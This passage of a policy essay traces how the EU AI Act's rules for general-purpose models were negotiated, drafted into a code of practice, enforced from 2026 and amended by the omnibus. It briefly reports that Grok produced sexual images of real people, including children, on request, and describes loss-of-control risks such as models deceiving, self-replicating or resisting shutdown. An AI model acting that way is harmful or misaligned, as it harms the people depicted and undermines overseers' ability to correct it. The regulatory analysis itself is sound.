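- find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- check the quality and possible bias of the training data;
- test the model for performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, with the help of independent experts;
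- write documentation for companies that build on the model, and register it in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted works they had trained on. All these requirements applied to open-source models too. The draft's list of requirements included "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research meaning that people can correct or switch off a system without it resisting. This brought an idea from the debate about loss of control into draft legal wording, in a list that most readers would have taken for ordinary engineering requirements.

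The text also gave developers some of what they wanted. Perrigo notes that Parliament had dropped earlier wording, opposed by OpenAI, that would have made general-purpose systems high-risk in themselves. An OpenAI spokesperson told him that the company supported a separate category for foundation models. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The separate category suited both people who wanted duties on models and OpenAI, which wanted to avoid the longer list of duties for high-risk systems. It is harder to show that OpenAI caused the change, because others also had reasons to want it.

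### France, Germany and Italy object

European companies objected quickly. On 30 June more than 150 executives, from firms such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the rules for foundation models would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. One of its organisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, a Paris company only a few months old.

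Lobbyists also turned to other institutions once Parliament had decided. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI in the first ten or eleven months of 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019–22. For senior Commission officials, the share was 86% over the same months of 2023. These figures don't measure what the meetings achieved. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also travelled to Europe to see top policymakers.

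In October the negotiators seemed to be moving towards a compromise with light duties for all models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Then, at a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's officials ended the meeting early. The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law.

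In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal duties, which they considered untested, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that companies could choose whether to sign up, but their commitments would then bind them. There would be no penalties at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails.

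The paper's main argument, as TechInformed reports it, was that the risks come from how people apply AI systems and not from "the technology itself". The Commission had reasoned similarly in 2021, as had Google in 2022. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued much the same in public that November, saying the Act should remain a product safety law with strict rules for applications.

Governments supported the argument more when European developers made it. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced investments worth about half a billion dollars, and France had Mistral. Chun and colleagues list President Macron's open lobbying for open-source developers such as Mistral among the influences on the Act. When the French presidency drafted duties for developers in May 2022, Mistral did not yet exist, and almost every company the duties would have affected was American or Chinese.

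France's reversal was only partial, though. Its 2022 text applied to systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, so it already treated use as the source of risk. The three governments objected mainly to duties Parliament had added in 2023 that applied regardless of use.

Parliament's negotiators answered that voluntary rules would have to cover what Parliament was already asking for. Voss wrote that even minimal self-regulation would need to include transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies. If the governments accepted those standards, it was hard to see why they should not be binding. The negotiators could also use the argument campaigners had made in 2022, that a company building on someone else's model cannot repair flaws inside it.

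On 28 November a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would make it a historic failure. There is no good evidence of how much the warning influenced the government.

In February 2024, after governments had approved the final text, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in the company. Critics in Parliament felt that the talk of European champions had misled them. The deal weakens the claim that sparing European developers from the rules would keep them independent of American ones, though it does not prove that Mistral was lobbying for Microsoft in 2023.

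### The December compromise

On 28 November, the Spanish presidency sent the ambassadors a compromise, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All developers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document them, and those whose models posed systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce it. The compromise described these duties as "very limited". It presumed that a model posed systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train or had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

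Eight days later, on the day the final talks began, negotiators had a new version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The computing threshold was now 10²⁵, ten times lower, and the test based on business users had gone from the article. (It survives in an annex to the final Act, as one of the things the Commission may consider when it designates a model.)

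A common rule of thumb shows what the numbers mean. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the final threshold. Google's PaLM of 2022, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵.

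A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered PaLM, one of 10²⁵ covered GPT-4 and very few others, and one of 10²⁶ would probably have covered no existing model. No European developer appears to have trained a model above 10²⁵ by then, which must have made that figure easier for the French and German governments to accept.

Chun and colleagues, relying on a podcast, report that Parliament wanted a threshold of 10²⁴, the Commission wanted 10²⁶, and 10²⁵ was the compromise. The presidency's draft confirms at least that 10²⁶ had been discussed. President Biden's executive order on AI had used 10²⁶ four weeks earlier. If the account is right, the negotiators chose 10²⁵ because it lay between the two proposals, although nobody had shown that danger begins there.

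Computing power is a practical first test because a developer can calculate it before training is finished and a regulator can check it without judging what the model can do. But it is a crude measure, since better methods can make a smaller model just as capable as a larger one. The negotiators therefore gave the Commission powers to designate other models and change the threshold, and let developers argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

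The idea of a separate class had also come from outside the institutions. RCG, a Spanish-language group that studies global catastrophic risks, had proposed one in a position paper for the trilogue, with a threshold based on computing power and no exception for open-source models. The paper cited a 2023 article on regulating frontier AI, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The final Act follows RCG on all these points. RCG had also wanted an independent AI Office, but the negotiators put the Office inside the Commission.

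The last round of talks began at 3 p.m. on 6 December and paused at 1 p.m. the next day. The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in those 22 hours, Agence Europe reports. They took until late on 8 December to settle the rest, above all police use of facial recognition.

### Which wording survived

The core wording changed with almost every draft.

| Date | Text | What it meant for developers |
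|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency | General-purpose systems "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" |
| May 2022 | French presidency | They "should be subject to proportionate and tailored requirements" |
| December 2022 | Council position | A later implementing act will specify which requirements apply and how |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Developers must find and reduce foreseeable risks before releasing any foundation model |
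| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | "Mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" |
| 6 December 2023 | Trilogue draft | Developers of systemic-risk models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" |

A comparison of the last binding proposals shows who gained what.

| Subject | Parliament, June | Presidency, 28 November | Trilogue draft, 6 December |
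|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the heaviest duties | All foundation models | Above 10²⁶ operations or 10,000 business users | Above 10²⁵ operations |
| Evaluation | All, with independent experts | All | Systemic-risk models only, including adversarial testing |
| Reducing risks | All | Systemic-risk models, from release onwards | Systemic-risk models, including during development |
| Reporting serious incidents | No specific duty | Systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk models |
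| Open-source models | Same duties | Exemption under discussion | Lighter duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

The deal gave developers duties that apply however their models are used, which neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had done. For most models, these duties mainly concern documentation and copyright. Parliament's more demanding requirements, to test for risks and reduce them, survived only for a handful of models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concludes that the deal severely watered down most binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code of practice. That is a fair comparison with Parliament's position, but the deal was much stricter than the joint paper of November, because it put the duties themselves into law and left the code to spell out how to meet them.

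For people worried about loss of control, the result was in some ways better than Parliament's text. Developers now had an explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and had to consider risks that arise before release. A recital in the December draft lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital isn't binding, but it gives officials a basis for treating loss of control as a systemic risk. But the duty to evaluate no longer mentioned independent experts, so developers could test their own models.

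### Why the argument succeeded

The release of ChatGPT is the usual explanation for these rules, but the timing of the EU's legislative process also mattered. No institution had adopted detailed duties for models before the release, and Parliament did so six months afterwards by a very large majority. ChatGPT surprised Americans too, but Congress passed no comparable law. The EU was already negotiating a proposal, and Parliament had not yet fixed its position. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, Parliament would probably have had to raise the subject for the first time in the trilogue.

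Advocates' early work explains why policymakers had the idea of placing duties on developers. The French draft, Voss's opinion and the Future of Life Institute's articles all came at least six months before ChatGPT, so its release can't explain why policymakers first considered such duties. But by the end of 2022 this work had produced only a promise of later rules, and the independent check before sale that the institute had asked for never became law. The influence of advocates' early work is easier to see in the content of the final rules than in the decision to have them.

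Parliament's bargaining position best explains why any of the rules survived November's objections. Its negotiators had a complete article to defend and a strong vote behind it, so the governments had to offer something to get it removed. The drafts partly support this explanation. Between 28 November and 6 December, the threshold fell tenfold and fundamental rights entered the definition of systemic risk. The presidency had meant to insist that the threshold be updated by implementing acts, over which governments have more say, but the Commission would now update it by delegated acts, which Parliament can veto. Other changes moved away from Parliament's position, such as limiting evaluation to the top class.

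The June 2024 elections explain the speed of the deal better than its content. Parliament had to vote by April, after lawyers and translators had finished with the text, and Spain wanted a deal before its presidency ended in December. Without a deal in time, everyone risked losing the law, or at least having to renegotiate it with new people. But that risk could just as well have led Parliament to give up its rules for models.

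Dated drafts of Article 28b would help distinguish these explanations. If Parliament's negotiators were already discussing binding duties for all models in the autumn of 2022, ChatGPT mattered less than most accounts suggest. Early drafts that share wording with advocates' proposals would strengthen the case that the advocates' groundwork mattered, particularly if no government or company had suggested the same words. Records of the ambassadors' discussions between 28 November and 6 December would show which of the three governments gave way and what it got in return.

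Parliament may also have made a concession on policing to get the rules on models. It accepted the police exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition in the same round of talks, after settling the chapter on models. The negotiators' notes on the order of concessions could show whether they traded one for the other.

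## How expert drafting and enforcement treat arguments about severe risk

The December 2023 deal obliged developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk. It did not settle which risks they had to look for, how thoroughly they had to test, or how much risk was too much. Other people have since answered those questions, mostly without a vote in Parliament. Advocates who had lost an argument in the trilogue could make it again to these people, and those who had won could still lose some of their gains.

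### Who fills in the details

Much of the detail is in the AI Office's guidelines and in the code of practice that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a possible bridge to a later technical standard.

The scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. The Commission can then put the model in the systemic-risk class, even if its developer used less computing power than the threshold. A researcher who finds a dangerous capability could therefore bring a model under the stricter duties by convincing the panel and the Commission, without having to persuade any members of Parliament.

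The code is voluntary, but companies have good reasons to sign it. The Commission and the board of member states' representatives have confirmed it as an adequate way to comply. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, which is why *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* describes the code as embedded in the enforcement system. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove in some other way that it meets them.

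Under the Act, the Commission can approve a code by an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out.

### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered assessing severe risks, reducing them by technical means and managing them inside a company. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three risk groups. Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, and Schaake is a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. The Office selected the chairs for expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography.

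Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including developers, academics, safety experts, governments and civil-society groups, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). A first consultation drew 427 submissions. The chairs then published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and received 354 survey responses on the first and 336 on the second. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final version, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before developers' duties began to apply.

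The drafting was rushed. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had mainly clarified and added detail, and that they might not have got to some points yet. A small charity that read the drafts closely could still get detailed wording to the drafters, which is much harder to do in a trilogue.

Model developers had more access to the drafting than other participants. Under Article 56 of the Act, in the version on the Future of Life Institute's website, the AI Office may invite all model developers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society and academia "may support the process". The chairs also held separate workshops for developers, in addition to the working-group meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory objected to this in its report on the drafting, *Coded for Privileged Access*.

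There is a practical case for the workshops, since developers know best what a test costs and whether it is feasible. But developers also had leverage that no rights group had, because a voluntary code would have been nearly useless if the main developers had refused to sign it. Particular changes are hard to trace to the workshops, though the text did get shorter. The number of commitments for developers of systemic-risk models fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final version. The chairs merged some commitments, but they also dropped all the numerical performance indicators they had proposed.

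### Which risks developers must assess

The list of risks changed less than the rest of the text, with one important exception. The table's first column relies on a summary in Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action*, and the last column relies on the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Listed | Must assess | Must assess |
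| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Must assess | Must assess |
| Loss of control | Listed, with automated AI research as a separate risk | Must assess; includes automated AI research | Must assess; includes models that create or improve other models |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Must assess | Must assess |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Must assess | Must consider |
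| Other harms to fundamental rights, such as loss of privacy | Not among the six listed risks | Must consider | Must consider |

The difference between "assess" and "consider" is large in practice. For each of the four risks specified in the final code, a developer must describe how the harm could happen, test the model with the best available methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It must also define measurable capability levels, including at least one the model has not reached, and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

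For everything else, the developer first lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decides which of them are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.

Suppose researchers find that a new model ranks women's job applications below equally good ones from men. Under the second draft, the developer would have had to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk and analyse it. Under the final code, it has to consider discrimination when it compiles its list of risks, but it might reasonably find that much weaker models have the same bias. It would then not have to analyse the risk further, because the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It must still analyse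 loss of control, however remote it considers the danger.

This was a considerable advance for people worried about loss of control, who had got only a recital in the trilogue. The code defines the risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals among the possible causes. Parliament had used the term "corrigibility" for much the same concern in 2023, but the term was dropped from the law.

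The code also partly restored independent testing, which the negotiators had dropped from Parliament's text. Signatories have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They are exempt if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer.

### Too much or too little?

Meta refused to sign the code. It said the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also wrote that the code contained measures far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

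The provision on outside evaluators shows what he could have meant. The Act's article on systemic risk requires developers to evaluate their models but not to let outsiders do it, and a recital mentions external testing only as an option. The usual reply, that the code adds no duties because a company can comply by other means, is correct in law but weaker in practice. The Commission has given signatories more predictable supervision, and officials will probably judge companies that stay outside the code against it.

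The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. "Forcing" is too strong a word, since Meta refused to sign, but Bertuzzi reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, made the opposite complaint. In March 2025 they wrote to Virkkunen that a code of practice must not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed on. Rights groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe also objected to making it optional to assess risks to rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), an academic study, describes considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme risks. It calls the result a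 compromise, but finds that the descriptions of the four specified risks hardly mention fundamental rights, except in the one on manipulation.

Both camps can quote the Act's definition of systemic risk. It lists negative effects on fundamental rights alongside those on health and safety, without ranking them. But it also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which fits help with a biological weapon better than it fits a biased ranking. In the second draft, the chairs gave similar reasons for their selection, explaining that they looked for risks that international frameworks recognised, that a developer could assess, and for which some testing practice existed.

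Those criteria don't fully explain the change, because the draft that set them out still had discrimination on the mandatory list. Between that draft and the final text, the chairs may have come to find the legal argument about capabilities more convincing, or developers may have persuaded them. The political climate had also changed, with a new American administration hostile to EU technology rules and a Commission that put competitiveness first.

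The AI omnibus has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, until December 2027. This makes one possible answer to the rights groups, that the Act deals with discrimination elsewhere, in those rules, weaker than it was in July 2025.

The code does not fully determine what developers must do. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission said that developers of the most advanced models had to address the four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office could therefore ask a developer why it had left a rights risk off its list.

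### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that the European Commission keeps updating, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

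In April the European Commission's list had 28 signatories. By September it had lost eight of them and gained one, but all the well-known developers stayed. Most signatories probably have no model in the systemic-risk class anyway. The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming that only five to fifteen companies would have to follow it.

xAI, one of the developers of the most capable models, accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks but rejected the ones on documentation and copyright. Several leading developers had already published frameworks for testing whether models could help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the safety chapter mostly required them to do more of what they were already doing. These companies may therefore resist arguments about severe risk less than arguments about training data, which could cost them money in licences and lawsuits.

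The AI Office also chairs a task force of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. Civil-society groups have seats on the advisory forum, but not on this task force.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could punish violations. The Commission says that during that year the AI Office received information from developers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve their practices. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, found the Office very cooperative in this period.

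Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to enforce the rules. A developer that breaks them risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Office can also commission an independent evaluation of a model, with access to its source code, Lawfare notes.

It sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets:

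- Questions about safety and security, independent external evaluations, and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models.
- Questions about copyright and training data, for more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their data and had not joined the informal dialogues.

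Sources disagree on the date of the requests: Mondaq gives 29 August and Mätzler gives 24 August. The earlier date must be closer, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on the requests on 26 August.

It is also not entirely clear whether the requests are binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. But Mondaq calls the requests to model developers legally binding, and the Act allows fines for developers that fail to comply with one, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the title. Agence Europe also reports that Virkkunen told Parliament in the spring that such requests would become mandatory in August.

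Borak connects the requests with the summer's hacking incidents, which involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. That is plausible for the safety questions, but the copyright questions have little to do with hacking, and the Office must have known for months which companies had published no summary. It is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that a test for loss of control is inadequate, so copyright holders may see results before safety campaigners do.

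On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments where it can examine advanced models itself. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support such testing.

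These steps barely bring the argument about severe risk to the fifth stage of a hearing. A request for information is a preliminary step before a possible investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and a spokesman's warning is not binding. The questions on external evaluations are still notable because they return to a demand that Parliament lost in the trilogue.

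### Do experts listen better than politicians?

Technical arguments about severe risk seem to have had more influence on the code than on the law. Loss of control moved from a recital to a risk that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. Discrimination went from a main concern of Parliament's position to something developers can rule out themselves. This is probably partly because members of Parliament have to defend a law to voters who know someone a computer has treated unfairly, while a working group has to write instructions that an engineer can follow. For hacking skills and knowledge of weapons, tests already existed.

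But the code is poor evidence about experts in general. The AI Office picked these experts, and some of them were known for taking severe risks seriously. A panel of discrimination lawyers would have been just as expert and would probably have written a different list. Large developers also had reasons to prefer a list that resembled their own frameworks. Published survey responses, sorted by type of respondent, would help show whether the case for listing discrimination failed on the merits or because of who objected to it.

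Politicians also listen to arguments about severe risk. In November 2026 the plenary called for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which is far more ambitious than anything in the code. Detailed arguments about what to test and who gets access to the model do better among experts.

This reduces accountability. No member of Parliament voted on the list of four risks, so voters who dislike it have nobody to vote out. Parliament could discuss the drafts with the chairs but could not amend the text, and it can veto the Commission's delegated acts but not the code. Developers send their full risk reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary, with sensitive parts removed, only where publication is necessary to deal with the risks.

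Outsiders also have few ways to complain. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, and insiders can report anonymously through a separate channel. A rights group that thinks a developer wrongly left discrimination off its list fits neither category, though it can write a letter or talk to the press.

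In some respects, though, the drafting of the code compares well with lawmaking. The chairs published every draft and explained many of their changes in boxes beside the text, whereas trilogue negotiators do neither. National governments' representatives also had to judge whether the code was adequate.

Parliament keeps some influence through questions and the budget. In the spring, Agence Europe reports, a member asked how many officials worked on advanced models. When the chairs of the safety chapter published it, they asked for an AI safety team of 100, better pay to attract technical experts, and an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. The Office has since opened the channel, but the team still has only about 40 people. The extra staff would cost far more than the channel, and Parliament and the Council have to approve the money.

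## How the 2026 simplification law admitted some arguments and excluded others

While the AI Office prepared to enforce the rules for the most capable models, Parliament and the national governments were changing other parts of the AI Act. The AI omnibus gave critics of the Act a chance to get it amended before most of its duties began. But the Commission had chosen which articles to open for amendment, and the negotiators wanted to finish before 2 August 2026, when the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. An argument that fit this scope and timetable could become law within months, while any other needed unusually strong backing or a scandal to succeed.

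### A proposal about implementation

The proposal the Commission published on 19 November 2025 described a real problem. Companies normally follow technical standards to show that a high-risk system complies, but the standards were late. Many governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would supervise companies. Without a change, a maker of recruitment software would have had to meet requirements on accuracy and data quality that nobody had yet turned into agreed tests.

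The proposal went further than a delay. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission also wanted to:

- replace companies' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to promote such training;
- stop requiring companies to register systems that they use in a sensitive field but consider low-risk;
- extend lighter paperwork from small firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up;
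- let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias;
- put the AI Office in charge of more AI systems.

The official title described the changes as "simplification of the implementation" of existing rules. This framing favoured requests to make those rules clearer or cheaper to follow. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, welcomed the proposal but wanted public buyers to prefer European products. That argument about technological sovereignty had little to do with implementing the AI Act, and the final law contains no such preference.

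The Commission also used the modest description to justify not carrying out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were "technical in nature". Its own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options, and it clearly had such a choice here. It could, for example, have delayed the rules only for small companies. Two months earlier, Parliament had asked for an assessment with every legislative proposal.

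Outsiders had four weeks, from 16 September to 14 October 2025, to answer the Commission's call for evidence on the digital omnibus. Business representatives asked for later dates, which campaign groups and individuals opposed. Small companies mostly asked for guidance and practical tools and cared less about changing the law.

The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from changing the training duty, and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay. These figures leave out harm to a job applicant whom an untested system wrongly rejects, so they help the case for fewer duties more than the case against.

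### Racing the deadline

In January 2026, after settling their dispute over who would lead, the committees chose Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara as rapporteurs. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reports that Kokalari promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules". According to Electron Libre, McNamara said he would not act hastily, although the Commission had hoped for a quick review. Parliament and the Council eventually moved very fast.

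| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The Council agrees its position |
| 18 March | Parliament's two lead committees adopt their report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions |
| 26 March | The plenary confirms Parliament's negotiating mandate |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal in the early morning |
| 2 June | The committees approve the deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions |
| 16 and 29 June | Parliament and then the Council adopt the law |
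| 24 July | The law appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 27 July | The law enters into force |

An EU law enters into force 20 days after publication unless it sets another date. For the omnibus, that would have been 13 August, eleven days too late. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), therefore took effect on the third day after publication "as a matter of urgency".

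The deadline gave governments a reason to refuse additions whatever their merits. In comments to the Council of the EU in late February, Finland opposed adding new bans because they could delay the law and leave companies too little notice. Denmark wanted the law's main objective to remain a targeted extension of deadlines.

Opponents of the delay could in theory also have used the deadline, by dragging out the talks until the high-risk duties began. But Parliament and the Council had both put the delay in their mandates, so neither had a reason to let that happen.

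The final law changed four important dates.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
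| At least one national "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

For some systems the delay could last much longer than the table suggests. High-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on sale before they started, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The AI Act already had this exception, but the omnibus gives companies up to 16 more months to benefit from it.

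### Four arguments and their results

Four of the arguments that people could have made about the Act in 2026 had very different results.

| Argument | Main sponsor | Frame | When it entered | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules because standards are not ready | Commission, with business support | Legal certainty and lower costs | In the November 2025 proposal | Fixed delays of 12 or 16 months |
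| Relieve industries that already follow product-safety laws | Germany, industry groups and Parliament's committees | Duplication and competitiveness | In Parliament's position, March 2026 | Machinery moves to its own rules; other sectors may get relief later |
| Ban systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | Spain in the Council; Parliament's committees | Dignity and protection of women and children | Early 2026, after the Grok scandal | New bans from 2 December 2026 |
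| Change the duties for the most capable models | None of the three institutions | Could have been safety or competitiveness | Not in any institution's main demands | Duties unchanged |

The institutions accepted the argument for delay most easily because it was the reason for the proposal. They disagreed mainly about how to set the start date. The Commission wanted the rules for sensitive uses to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council preferred a fixed date of 2 December 2027.

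A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it can only make the delay longer. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the standards were ready, the rules would have started on 1 August under its version of the law. Under the final law, they start four months later, no matter how early the standards are ready.

Industry groups disagreed about when the rules should start to apply. CCIA Europe asked for the fixed dates that the legislators chose. SME United, another association of small firms, wanted the start to depend on standards and guidance, while telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe's success is weak evidence of its influence, because the Commission's proposal already included both dates as the latest possible ones, and governments such as Ireland's also wanted a predictable timetable. CCIA Europe also wanted existing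 systems to have a year to start marking AI-generated content, but the Commission had proposed six months, Parliament's committees wanted three, and the negotiators settled on four.

### Relief for machine makers

Manufacturers of machines, toys and medical devices already have to follow product safety laws. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations wrote to Parliament and the Council that the AI Act would duplicate or contradict these laws, and that any AI requirements should go in the sectoral laws instead. The Council's position, adopted a day later, offered companies only guidance on how to combine the two sets of rules. Parliament's committees went further and proposed that duties could be "less stringent for products governed by sectoral laws", an idea the plenary kept. The committees voted six days after the letter, so it probably came too late to explain their position, but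 the companies may have made the case earlier.

In the May deal, the negotiators accepted the German approach only in part, Eunews (2026) reports. They accepted it in full for machinery. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machine makers should then have one set of rules. Whether workers are equally safe will depend on how well the Commission writes those requirements.

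By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to identify duties it can limit for makers of medical devices, lifts and toys because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The argument therefore moves to the Commission, where each industry will have to persuade officials that its own law is good enough. Parliament and the Council can veto the result but not amend it.

The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. In a factory press, for example, a camera system that stops the machine when a hand comes too close counts as a safety component. Software that adjusts the press's speed to save energy counts only if its failure could endanger somebody.

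The machinery change also shows that the scope was less rigid than it looked. The Commission had proposed to amend two laws, the AI Act and one on civil aviation, and the negotiators added a third, the machinery law. A large industry with an important government behind it could evidently get the proposal widened, particularly as supporters could call the change simplification.

### How Grok changed the negotiations

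The ban on sexual images could not be justified as simplification in the same way, and it was not in the Commission's proposal. Around the turn of the year, users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok often did so, including with pictures of children, and the results spread on the platform. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) links the new ban to public anger over such images. Eunews reports that Kokalari defended the ban at a press conference in May by saying that "we all know what Grok and X did a few months ago".

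The scandal broke at a convenient time for supporters of a ban, after the Commission had published its proposal but before Parliament or the Council had adopted a position, so both could still add a ban. Spain proposed one in the Council. In the February comments, Ireland and Slovenia supported it, though Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. Belgium agreed with the aim but did not want the ban to delay the omnibus, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to say whether it could be included. By 13 March the ban was in the Council's position, despite Finland's objection, and five days later the committees adopted their own.

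The European Parliament and the Council both wanted a ban, so the negotiators only had to agree on its wording. Parliament's committee report focused on images of identifiable people, while the Council's text also covered child sexual abuse material. The final law covers both.

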